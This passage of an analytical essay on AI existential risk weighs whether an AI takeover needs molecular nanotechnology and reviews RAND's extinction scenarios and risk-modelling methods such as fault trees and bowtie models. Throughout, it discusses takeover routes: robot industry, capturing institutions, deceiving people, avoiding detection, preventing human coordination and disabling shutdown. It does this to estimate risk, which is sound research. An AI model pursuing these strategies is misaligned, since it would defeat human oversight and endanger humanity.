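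*Contra EY*, another LessWrong essay written within days of *AGI Ruin*, disputes that such a system could skip trial and error. It accepts that the system would be far more intelligent than humanity but expects the system to depend on humans to carry out its experiments. New technologies with little earlier work to build on have taken decades to develop. The first mass-produced aeroplane came 27 years after the Wright brothers began, and the first mass-produced messenger RNA vaccine came 36 years after messenger RNA was first synthesised. The essay concludes that an AI system would need 30 years or more.

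These intervals depend heavily on the starting date chosen. *Contra EY* counts 40 years to the atomic bomb, starting from Einstein's paper on relativity. Counting from the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 gives less than seven. A commenter on the essay pointed out that many inventions were delayed until better materials existed or until someone worked on them, so the intervals include years of neglect. An AI system with a strong reason to finish would not put the project aside. Still, those seven years included a huge industrial effort by a government that did not need to hide it from its own workforce and suppliers.

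How much time an AI system saves by thinking faster depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a technology would take human researchers 30 years, with 20 spent on thinking and 10 on experiments and construction. An AI system that thought infinitely fast would still need 10 years. If it could also do the experiments and construction ten at a time, it would need one year. But many experiments have to be done in sequence, because each failure determines what to try next.

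Simulation could reduce the number of experiments. Scientists know the physical laws that govern atoms, but they can solve the equations exactly only for very small systems. For anything larger they use approximations, and good ones can take a supercomputer days or weeks. Engineers face a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy with circuits, whose physics they also understand well. One commenter on *Contra EY* cites an AI tool from the chipmaker Nvidia that cut a three-hour calculation to three seconds with 94% accuracy. The tool is excellent for trying out ideas, but an engineer would still run the slow calculation before paying a factory to make the chip.

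Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Critics had told him that even a superintelligence might be unable to make such predictions. *Contra EY* answers that AlphaFold gives one stable shape for a protein that may change shape in the body, and that it can't handle groups of proteins or the small molecules that bind to them. Part of that answer is out of date, because AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. But it still mostly predicts static structures, and knowing the shape of one part isn't enough to show that a machine made of thousands of parts will work.

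Some commenters argue from computational complexity that no AI system could replace experiments with simulation. Many problems in chemistry belong to classes with no known fast general method, and computer scientists strongly suspect that none exists. Others reply that this concerns the hardest cases, and a designer can choose easy ones. If the energy needed to break a bond varies by 5%, the designer can apply 10% more than the average and ignore the details. The designer can also include backups for the parts that are hardest to predict.

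The reply refutes the general impossibility argument. It gives less support to the idea that nanotechnology could be developed quickly, because a designer can allow for a 5% error only after learning that the error is 5%, and that generally takes measurement. In one of the two simulations of the germanium tool, it worked one time in five, and in the other it worked every time. A safety margin doesn't help a designer who doesn't know which simulation to believe. An AI system could learn a lot from published experiments, but these contain little about machines of this kind, since nobody has built one.

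Titotal's critic thought that a million cooperating superintelligences might succeed within a few years and put the chance at about 50%, which he described as a number pulled from nowhere. He suggested spreading one's credence over orders of magnitude of research effort. For example, the first tenfold increase over everything humans have done might have a 5% chance of being enough, and each further increase a 5% chance if the earlier ones were not. After n tenfold increases, the chance of success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Reaching 50% would then take about 14 of them, or a hundred trillion times the human effort so far. If each tenfold increase had a 20% chance, three would give about 49%. The method is sensible, but the result depends on the chance assigned to each tenfold increase, for which there is almost no evidence.

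Titotal doubts that the laboratories for such an effort could exist within a year. An AI system that hires people to run experiments must work at their pace, and one that wants to avoid people must first get them to build an automated laboratory. Keeping the work secret makes both harder. Titotal thinks an AI system with the support of a cooperative nation could have the laboratory in a year or two, but a system that already commands a nation might not need nanotechnology to take over. He adds that if the work took ten years or more, AI systems would probably have found better ways to take over by then.

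### Manufacturing without people

People who find nanotechnology hard to believe often suggest that Yudkowsky use an engineered pandemic as his example instead. He objects that a pandemic would kill the people an AI system depends on without replacing the work they do. They provide the electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually new chips that its computers need, so the system would soon stop working without them. It would therefore need its own manufacturing before it had any reason to kill them. He mentions the possibility that it could build computing hardware by repurposing algae, which are already solar-powered factories that copy themselves.

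This is a strong argument, but its conclusion is about independence from human industry, and nanotechnology would be only one way to achieve that. Yudkowsky seems to accept this. When a commenter suggested that a moderately intelligent AI could use existing robots to rebuild an economy after a collapse, Yudkowsky called the claim false but added that he would expect a superintelligence to manage it.

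*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI takeover could rely on robots even if nanotechnology doesn't work and no AI system becomes vastly more intelligent than people. The author thinks many readers reject the usual story because it assumes both nanotechnology and vastly superhuman intelligence, which they consider unlikely. An AI system that gained control of one country, perhaps behind a human figurehead, could have robots build more robots until it no longer needed human workers. The author guesses this might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty.

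A year looks very optimistic. In the essay, the robot economy also grows to roughly the size of the world economy. If it started at a thousandth of that size, it would have to double ten times in the year, or about once every five weeks. An engineer quoted in *Contra EY* says chips alone take 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw material to finished product. Existing factories don't help much, because each makes a narrow range of goods and relies on people to bring materials, change the equipment and test the results. *Contra EY* estimates that AI systems will need at least 30 years before robots can replace people throughout the supply chain.

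On the other hand, an AI system would not need most of the world economy, much of which feeds, houses, treats and entertains people. It also would not need production to be cheap. In a debate about whether AI systems could outlast civilization, one participant argued that chipmakers have optimized their supply chain for cost, and that a far simpler one would be enough for a system that could accept slow machines and build a large number of them.

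The same participant imagined that everyone had died and one AI system with the ability of a great scientist was left with a chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Chips and panels can last for decades, so the system would have time to collect more and learn to make replacements. His opponent had expected the power grid to fail within days and thought AI systems might be unable to keep producing robots for centuries. He conceded that a system with its own solar power could rebuild, painfully and slowly. But he also expected the first dangerous systems to need far more computing power than one chip supplies, in which case scattered solar panels wouldn't keep them running.

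How long an AI system needs to become independent depends partly on how much work people have already handed to machines, because robots that people build for their own purposes could shorten the process. A RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that millions of robots already in use could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries." The paper treats this as something for governments to prepare for and expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings.

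### The case that there are many routes, and the case that there are none

If nanotechnology proved impossible, an estimate of AI risk should fall only to the extent that it relied on nanotechnology. Commenters on titotal's review debated this using the example of someone who warns that a saboteur will sink a ship and, whenever asked how, says the saboteur will blow up the boiler. Learning that the saboteur can't blow up the boiler is some evidence that the ship is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the saboteur is to have another method, and on whether the person giving the warning ever had another one in mind.

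Some accounts of AI takeover never relied on nanotechnology. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes people gradually losing control as they hand over more decisions to AI systems, without nanotechnology or biological weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) gives nanotechnology a smaller part than *AGI Ruin* did. The AI system in the book's central story first acquires money, human helpers and robots, while a disease it has engineered makes people more dependent on it. Advanced molecular machines come late, when people are already losing. Yudkowsky and Soares present this story as one way events could go. Their main argument is that people can predict defeat by a much stronger opponent without predicting its moves, as a beginner can against a chess champion.

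The chess comparison works if the contest depends mostly on thinking, which critics of takeover stories doubt. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to full production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten to build and fit out, although neither project was short of intelligent people. An AI system would have to develop new weapons in secret, with less equipment, and be confident that they would work the first time. Governments could freeze its money, and it would also need many human helpers. Past conquerors won followers partly through personal presence and a record of success, and an AI system that worked through a human leader would be at that leader's mercy.

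Together, these objections make a quick, hidden takeover much less plausible. They are weaker against a slow takeover in which people openly build the factories and robots because they are useful. *Contra EY* argues that nanofactories would take decades, but still expects Yudkowsky's predictions to come true in the long run, after AI systems have persuaded people to let them run the supply chains.

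The number of possible routes to takeover can also be a poor guide to the risk. If every route needs secrecy, human helpers and reliable robots, one effective defence could block them all.

### RAND's extinction scenarios

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests what an AI system could do without any new molecular technology. Michael Vermeer, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician went about it. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for one. They did not ask whether an AI system would want to kill everyone. They examined three existing dangers:

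| Scenario | What the RAND team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction possible, but they could not determine how likely |
| Deliberate warming of the climate | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

Vermeer writes that even if an AI system fired all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in existence, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population, because people live in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, an AI system would also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but industry can produce much more powerful greenhouse gases, and a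 few hundred million tonnes of those could do so.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's list of what an AI system would need in order to pose a true extinction threat in any of the scenarios:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to integrate with key systems that link computers to physical equipment
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
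- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection

Vermeer says that an attempt to cause human extinction would fail if any of the four were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The list includes independence from human maintainers but not nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thinks an AI system would need this independence because he assumes it wants to go on existing afterwards, whereas in RAND's scenarios it has to keep working after society collapses to kill the last survivors. Even an AI system that did not care about its own survival would therefore need some independence, though perhaps only for a few years.

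The report supports both the view that extinction doesn't strictly require nanotechnology and the view that it would be very difficult without it, but gives no probability for either. It treats its scenarios separately, although the RAND team acknowledges that an attacker could combine them and that a reduced population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. The team also left out methods that people haven't thought of yet, which Yudkowsky and Carlsmith both worry about most.

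### Whether disempowerment needs independence

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) objects mainly that the RAND report considered only extinction, although permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe. Those who seize power seldom kill everyone they intend to rule. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands, with a population of about nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. The Observatory argues that once an AI system had control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

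The example shows that conquest can require little killing, but Germany had an army in the country and its own industry to supply it. The occupation also lasted only five years, because other countries defeated Germany. A worldwide takeover would leave no outside power to defeat the AI system, which is a reason to think the takeover could last. But the AI system would depend on the people it ruled, who could stop running the power stations.

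Human dictators also depend on other people's work. Stalin could not have run the Soviet railways by himself. He stayed in power because the people he depended on did not act together against him, and an AI system that could watch and deceive people on a large scale might be better than he was at preventing such coordination. Dependence on human workers therefore doesn't rule out a takeover, though it gives people a way to reverse one. To make its control permanent, the AI system would have to indefinitely prevent a coordinated refusal to work, or replace the workers with machines while in power.

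The answer to whether independence is a prerequisite therefore differs by outcome:

| Outcome | Does the AI system have to do without human workers? |
|---|---|
| It takes control | No |
| Its control becomes permanent | Either it does, or it must keep people from ever acting together |
| Humanity dies out and the AI system survives | Yes, before too few people are left to maintain it |
| Humanity dies out and the AI system doesn't need to survive | For long enough to reach the last survivors, on RAND's analysis |

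None of these rows requires nanotechnology, but it would save time. If an AI system could develop it within months, the system might stop needing human workers before anyone knew there was a conflict. Without it, the system would probably need years of visible industrial growth, during which people could notice and shut it down, or keep building robots because they were profitable. An estimate that replaced "nanotechnology is feasible" with "AI systems can do without human workers by a given date" would capture more of what the two sides disagree about. The analyst could then treat nanotechnology as one of several things that would bring that date forward.

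## Calculating with several possible routes to catastrophe

An AI system might take control by building molecular nanotechnology, running an economy of robots, or capturing the institutions people use to govern themselves. After assigning a probability to each route, an analyst still has to combine those probabilities. In the worked example below, the choice of method changes the estimate by a factor of more than four.

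### AND, OR and the trees built from them

If a catastrophe requires two conditions, A and B, the analyst multiplies as Carlsmith did, taking the probability of B on the supposition that A holds. If either condition is enough, she needs the probability of A or B. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, gives the general formula:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(A or B) is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). We subtract the last term because adding P(A) to P(B) double-counts the cases where both hold. If A and B are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds doesn't change the probability of the other, P(A or B) is one minus the chance that neither holds, or 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)). If A and B can never both hold, there is no overlap to subtract, and P(A or B) is P(A) + P(B).

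A fault tree is a diagram made of these two operations. The analyst puts the failure at the top and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. Engineers introduced the method in 1961 to study a missile launch control system. Jahanian's example is an industrial safety device that fails if both of its ways of detecting a hazard fail, or if both of its valves fail. Engineers call the smallest combinations of faults that are enough to cause the failure "minimal cut sets". This device has seven, and one of them, the failure of both valves, accounts for about 95% of the total failure probability of 0.0045%. In an estimate of AI risk, a cut set is everything that has to go wrong along one complete route to catastrophe.

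The figure for the valves is correct only if they fail independently. Each has a 0.66% chance of being out of order at any given time, and squaring that gives a 0.0043% chance that both are. But the valves are identical, so they could share a defect. If that defect always made them fail together, the chance of losing both would be 0.66%, about 150 times higher.

An event tree runs forwards from a starting event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company releasing an AI model that can create very convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect those attacks and, if they don't, whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. Each path ends in a different outcome, from minor disruption to widespread power failure. The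 analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path. Because the paths exclude one another, she can then add the probabilities of those that end in disaster.

Analysts often use fault trees and event trees together, with a fault tree supplying the probability at each branch of an event tree. The first large-scale use of both was in a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

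### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, exists and tries to take control. Given that, it might succeed in three ways:

- Nanotechnology: 8%. There is a 10% chance that the technology is available to the system and, if it is, an 80% chance that the system succeeds with it.
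- Robot-run industry: 12%.
- Capture of institutions: 15%.

Each figure is the chance that the route would work, so two or three of them could work in the same world.

| Assumption about the routes | Chance of success, given an attempt | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology is necessary | 8% | 1.6% |
| Any route is enough, and their successes overlap completely | 15% | 3.0% |
| Any route is enough, and they are independent | 31.2% | 6.2% |
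| Any route is enough, and their successes never overlap | 35% | 7.0% |
| 25% credence that nanotechnology is necessary, otherwise independent routes | 25.4% | 5.1% |

If nanotechnology is necessary, the risk is 0.20 × 0.08 = 1.6%. If any one route is enough and the three are independent, the AI system fails only if all three routes fail. The chance of that is 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.85 = 68.8%, which leaves a 31.2% chance of success and a risk of 0.20 × 0.312 = 6.2%.

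Complete overlap means that whenever a less likely route would work, the more likely ones would work too. Nanotechnology and robots then add nothing to the 15% for institutions, and the risk is 3.0%. If no two routes would ever work in the same world, the analyst adds all three, and the risk is 7.0%. As long as any one route is enough, the risk is between 3.0% and 7.0%, however the routes depend on one another.

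The last row is for an analyst who doesn't know whether nanotechnology is necessary. She weights the two risk estimates by her credence in each case: 0.25 × 1.6% + 0.75 × 6.2% = 5.1%. Each extra ten percentage points of credence that it is necessary would lower her overall estimate by about half a percentage point.

The analyst could easily apply that 25% twice. The 12% and 15% have to be the chances of success if nanotechnology is not necessary. If she reached them by considering everything, including the possibility that nothing works without nanotechnology, they would already include the discount. She would then have to divide them by 0.75 to remove it, giving 16% and 20%, and her combined estimate would be 6.1%, not 5.1%.

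The OR calculation also assumes that the AI system ends up using whichever route would work. If it can't tell in advance which one that is, and people would shut it down after one failure, its best choice is the 15% route, and the risk is 3.0% even if the routes are independent. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out attacks that combine routes. A modest robot workforce and a partial hold over a government might each be too little alone but enough together, a possibility the RAND team acknowledged for its own extinction scenarios. That combination would be another cut set with its own probability, and it could raise the risk above 7.0%.

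### Causes that the routes share

Routes to catastrophe are not mutually exclusive, and they are unlikely to be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about four pathways: misaligned AI systems acting on their own, human misuse, failures inside organizations, and competition between developers. For example, competition can weaken safeguards, and misuse can involve systems that act autonomously. They do not attempt a combined figure, which they say would require explicitly accounting for how the pathways overlap and depend on one another.

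In the worked example, at least two causes affect every route. One is the AI system's ability, since a more capable system would probably be better at designing molecules, running factories and manipulating officials. Jackson and colleagues expect AI capabilities to rise together, and note that a model useful for writing malware is also likely to be useful for avoiding detection. The other cause is the human response, since a government that noticed the system early and acted competently could obstruct all three routes.

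Shared causes like these make the routes tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the estimate from 6.2% towards 3.0%. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the human response is good enough to defeat every route. To keep the original averages of 8%, 12% and 15%, the chances under a poor response must double to 16%, 24% and 30%. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one works under a poor response is 1 − 0.84 × 0.76 × 0.70 = 55.3%. The overall risk is then 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.553 = 5.5%.

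This calculation treated the shared cause as a separate condition and worked through each case separately. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) describes the same technique for fault trees that share components. For each possible state of the shared components, the analyst can treat the rest of the trees as independent.

An event tree also gives 5.5% if the analyst updates the later branches. If the AI system tries nanotechnology first and fails, that is some evidence that the human response is good, so the chance of success through robot-run industry falls from 12% to 11.0%. If that fails too, the chance of success through institutions falls from 15% to 11.7%. An analyst who left these chances at 12% and 15% would get 6.2% again.

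The 20% chance that a misaligned system exists and makes an attempt is a shared cause, which is easy to miss if different people estimate different routes. Working separately, they would report overall risks of 1.6%, 2.4% and 3.0%. Combining those figures as if they were independent gives 6.8%, because the calculation treats the AI system's existence as a separate chance event for each route. Jahanian shows that factoring out the conditions common to every cut set never raises the result, and that simply adding the cut sets gives the highest figure, here 7.0%.

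Adding a route to the list can also count the same risk twice if its description overlaps with others. The estimate should rise only if the new route includes ways for the AI system to succeed that the list had left out. Suppose a reviewer proposes a fourth route, in which the system blackmails a head of state, and gives it 10%. If that route were independent of the others, it would raise the estimate from 6.2% to 7.6%. But if the 15% for capturing institutions already covered blackmail, the estimate should stay at 6.2%.

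If a catastrophe requires several safeguards to all fail, as in Cappelen and colleagues' model, shared causes of failure raise the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that protections which look separate may rely on the same communications, infrastructure or institutions, so the number of protections is a poor measure of how safe people are. An analyst who assumes independence will therefore tend to overstate the risk from a list of alternative routes and understate the risk that a series of safeguards will all fail, so a model that contains both can be wrong in either direction.

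### Why most models assume independence anyway

Jackson and colleagues, whose report draws on a workshop with 22 experts, say that analysts can't model dependence properly because there are too many possible correlations between inputs. A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which may be correlated, so five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have forty-five. Most current models assume that the inputs are independent, which they say is rarely justified.

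Even pairwise correlations do not fully describe how conditions depend on one another, because three conditions can be related in ways that no pair of them reveals. Fully describing n yes-or-no conditions takes 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities, which is 31 for five conditions and 1,023 for ten. Like Walker and colleagues, Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty added by extra inputs can outweigh their benefit. Jackson and colleagues also see the effort of modelling dependence well as a strong practical reason to keep models small.

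Independence is the standard assumption in fault trees, and *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) gives the usual justification that the gates already capture all the dependencies. That is reasonable if the analyst has included the shared causes in the tree. But if she has drawn three routes side by side and left out the human response that affects them all, the gates don't capture the dependency it creates between them.

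A Bayesian network is a compromise between assuming that events are independent and estimating a probability for every combination of them. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which each effect has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose the three routes in the example depend only on whether the AI system is highly capable and whether the human response is good. If those two causes are independent, the network needs one probability for each cause and four for each route, or 14 in total, instead of 31. This advantage disappears if everything affects everything else, since a route with ten direct causes would need 1,024 probabilities.

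### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

A decade ago, Barrett and Baum (2016) published a fault tree for AI catastrophe in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. It covers scenarios in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, gains a decisive advantage over them and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

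- It is possible for superintelligence to arise through this kind of self-improvement.
- People build a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the system's goals safe fail.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the system from acting unsafely.

Below these, the tree branches into alternatives. The seed AI might have a new design, for instance, or be an emulation of a whole human brain. Brain emulation leads to another AND gate, because someone would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and run it. Barrett and Baum left every probability blank because they thought many of the values were highly uncertain and would take much more research to estimate rigorously.

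Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use in one part of the tree. Developers could try to make a system's goals safe before launching it, while it improves itself, or both. If either effort is sufficient, the goals are unsafe only when both fail, which is an AND gate. If both efforts are needed, one failure is enough to make the goals unsafe, which is an OR gate. They labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested that an analyst could give each version a probability. The worked example does this for nanotechnology with its 25% credence. If each effort has an independent 40% chance of failure, the AND gate gives a 16% chance of unsafe goals and the OR gate gives 64%.

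AND and OR gates are easy to confuse in ordinary language. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the measures to contain a finished superintelligence fail. In their next sentence, they restate this as the AI system becoming superintelligent and then not being contained, which requires both failures. The second version fits the rest of the model better. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, containment would fail 75% of the time under the first version and 25% under the second.

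Like Carlsmith's premises, the tree does not include the dispute about nanotechnology, because in the tree a superintelligence gains its decisive advantage as soon as containment fails, whatever technologies exist. Barrett and Baum also assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, so probabilities for their six conditions would give a lower figure than an estimate that counts permanent loss of control as one.

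Putting numbers on the whole tree would be a large task. The branch on making goals safe covers three approaches, five ways for each to fail and two stages at which each failure could happen. That makes 30 entries, with 435 pairwise correlations.

### A bowtie model of loss of control

A bowtie diagram has a fault tree on the left, an event tree on the right and the event they share in the middle. A preprint from June 2026 uses one to estimate the probability that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Six threats stand on the left. Each has a base probability, and two or three barriers that might stop it. The model multiplies the base probability by the chance that every barrier fails, then adds the results for the six threats. With the preprint's central values, the calculation is:

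| Threat | Base probability | Chance that all barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI only pretends to share human goals | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI disables shutdown mechanisms | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

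The contributions add up to 12.4% before rounding. The preprint also gives a range for each input. Across 1,000 draws from those ranges, the median result was 12.8%, and 90% of results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

That range is narrow because the preprint assumes that the threats exclude one another. Adding their contributions is correct only under that assumption, which is false because an AI system that seeks power has a reason both to deceive people and to disable shutdown mechanisms. If the threats did exclude one another, the base probabilities would imply an 89% chance that exactly one arises by 2070. At the top of their ranges, the probabilities add up to 128%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events.

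Treating the six contributions as independent gives 11.8%, which is only slightly lower. If they overlapped completely, the result would be 2.7%. The model also assumes that barriers fail independently. If the barriers against each threat always failed together, the total would be 38%. The same individual probabilities can therefore give totals from 2.7% to 38%.

The random draws add to the problem. Better alignment techniques are a barrier against three of the threats, but the simulation draws a separate value for them each time, so high and low draws tend to cancel out. In the preprint, setting all six base probabilities to the bottom of their ranges gave 8.2%, and setting them all to the top gave 17.9%. Both results fall outside the preprint's 90% range.

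The right side of the diagram shows six consequences of losing control, which also have barriers. Two of these consequences clearly fit the definition of existential catastrophe. With the central values, human disempowerment or extinction gets through its barriers 22.8% of the time, and permanent lock-in of non-human values does so 39% of the time. Multiplying these by the 12.8% chance of losing control gives 2.9% and 5.0%. Because both could happen, the chance of at least one is between 5.0% and 7.9%. The 12.8% also includes losses of control that people could later reverse.

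The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if control is lost, and concludes that efforts to limit the damage would mostly work. However, its formula already multiplies severity by the probability of losing control. Without that step, the score is about 14, above the maximum of 10, because the formula adds up consequences that can occur together.

The inputs are no more reliable than the structure. The preprint takes them from published estimates and expert surveys, but according to its notes, the figures are often inferences that no source states. One source for the 60% chance that containment fails is a set of role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky discussed persuading a human guard to let an AI out. The 18% for power-seeking comes from the 5% median for extinction in the survey of AI researchers and from Carlsmith's 80% for incentives, neither of which measures how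 likely power-seeking is. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty appears in the notes for five inputs. Three of these concern the threat that an AI system only pretends to share human goals. They are the base probability of the threat and the chances that two of the barriers against it fail, and the model multiplies them as though they rested on separate evidence. The preprint counts the agreement between its 12.8% and published expert estimates in the model's favour, but many of its inputs came from those same estimates.

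## Uncertainty about when and how advanced AI is developed

The models described so far represent only whether advanced AI arrives before a deadline, but the risk also depends on how it arrives. A system that one company develops in 2028, after a year of very rapid progress, would probably pose a different risk from systems that a dozen companies improve slowly until 2060. The date, the speed of improvement, the kind of system and the number of developers make up a development path, and a change in any of them can alter several other probabilities in an estimate.

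### One estimate from several paths

Suppose an analyst divides the years before her deadline into an early and a late period. She thinks advanced AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, because researchers will have had less time to work on alignment.

| Path | Probability | Risk of catastrophe on this path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives early | 40% | 15% | 6.0% |
| AI arrives late | 40% | 8% | 3.2% |
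| AI does not arrive before the deadline | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Her overall estimate is 9.2%. A colleague who puts the risk at 11.5% whenever the AI arrives gets the same figure, because 0.80 × 0.115 = 9.2%, so readers can't tell from the total alone whether an estimate depends on timing. But the two would disagree about policy. If a treaty pushed every early arrival into the late period, her estimate would fall to 0.80 × 0.08 = 6.4%, while his would stay at 9.2%. She would also want safety research finished soon, since early arrival accounts for nearly two thirds of her total.

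The breakdown also shows how her estimate should change as time passes. If the early period ends without such an AI, the chance of a late arrival rises to 0.40 / 0.60 = 67%, and her estimate falls to 5.3%, even though she has learned nothing new about alignment. The worlds with no arrival add nothing to her estimate only because of her deadline, since AI could still cause a catastrophe in them later.

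The 6.4% is less reliable than it looks because it relies on her 8% estimate, which is the risk in worlds where AI arrives late without anyone delaying it, perhaps because it is hard to build. A delay imposed by treaty could be more dangerous if chips kept improving in the meantime and developers then had far more computing power to use all at once. It could also be safer if governments used the time well. She therefore needs a separate estimate of the treaty's effect on the risk.

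Adding the other features of a path quickly makes the estimate unmanageable. With two options each for date, speed, kind of system and number of developers, there are 16 paths. The analyst then needs 15 probabilities for the paths and 16 for the risks, one per path. Nobody has the evidence to estimate each one separately, so the analyst needs some account of how the features affect one another.

### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks map

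*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents a detailed map of this kind. The project started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. Each box on the map is a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity. An arrow between two boxes means that information about one should change the probability of the other, whether or not one causes the other.

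The map centres on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that humans do. To estimate when HLMI will arrive, the project first works out how much computing power a developer could afford each year by dividing the largest likely budget by the price of computation. A race between companies or a government project on the scale of the Apollo programme would raise the budget.

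The map then considers seven ways to build HLMI:

- deep learning with ordinary improvements
- artificial evolution
- hybrids of statistical and symbolic methods
- designs taken from cognitive science
- emulation of a whole human brain
- systems that borrow the brain's low-level mechanisms without copying its structure
- methods nobody has proposed yet

Most methods of developing high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) need both enough hardware and the right software, so these two requirements combine through an AND gate. The methods themselves combine through an OR gate, because HLMI arrives as soon as any one of them succeeds.

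Molecular nanotechnology could make AI arrive sooner. Manufacturing with atomic precision might keep making computation cheaper after conventional chips stop improving, and the scanners needed for brain emulation may require nanotechnology. An analyst who becomes more confident in nanotechnology may therefore have to change her estimate of both when AI arrives and what it can do afterwards.

Taking the earliest of several uncertain dates biases the result toward early dates. Suppose all seven methods would really succeed in 2060, but the analyst's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of ten years. The earliest of her seven estimates will be more than 13 years too early on average. AND gates, which take the latest date, have the opposite bias. If hardware and software would both be ready in 2060, the later of two estimates with errors of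 that size will be between five and six years too late on average. The project recognized both biases but didn't know which was larger, so it corrected for neither.

The project also estimated when HLMI would be developed by comparing it with past achievements, without considering particular methods. In one illustration, it counted two successes (nuclear energy and the internet) and one failure so far (a cure for cancer) over about 88 years of serious effort, a success rate of 2.3% per year. After an adjustment for the decades that AI researchers had already spent without success, the chance for 2022 was 0.9%. A comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions gave 0.3%. With the same formula, the chance of HLMI by 2070 is about 31% using the first comparison and 13% using the second. These figures differ only because the project compared AI to different things.

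In the project's model, early arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and a sudden jump in ability also tend to go together, because a short wait is treated as a sign that few breakthroughs remain and that each is probably a large step. The kind of system matters too. For example, 99% of a brain emulation would presumably not have 99% of the brain's abilities, and the last piece could add most of them. A sudden jump would tend to leave one developer in front, while methods that are easy to copy would spread HLMI among many developers.

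*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* connects these features to two broad kinds of failure. In the first, a misaligned AI system, or a coalition that includes one, gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Fast progress makes this more likely because it leaves people less time to notice and correct misbehaviour and lets the leader pull further ahead. In the second, nobody gains a decisive advantage, but many AI systems gradually acquire influence until humans can no longer change course. This can happen because the systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want, or because many of them act against people at once. It can also happen when systems do exactly what their owners ask, if competition between the owners destroys most of what they value.

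The map includes a calculation for the simplest form of decisive advantage, in which a developer's own economy outgrows everyone else's. If the developer starts with 1% of the world economy and the rest stands still, it needs about 6.6 doublings to reach half. A one-year lead over competitors would be enough if the developer's economy doubled every month, because reaching half would take less than seven months, but not if it doubled every year, because that would take more than six and a half years. The project treats half the world economy as an upper limit on the advantage needed, since people have often taken over countries and companies through manipulation or debt while owning far less than half of them.

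Slower progress among several developers therefore reduces one risk but still allows another. In the worked example, an analyst who considered only a sudden takeover might set the 8% for late arrival too low, because a slow arrival gives the economy more time to become dependent on AI systems.

The map has serious gaps. It can't represent feedback loops, such as early AI systems enlarging the economy that pays for later ones. Its section on failures leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds where only some advanced systems are aligned. The project described the map before collecting most of the probabilities it would need, and left that to later work that included an interactive model.

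### Froolow's race model

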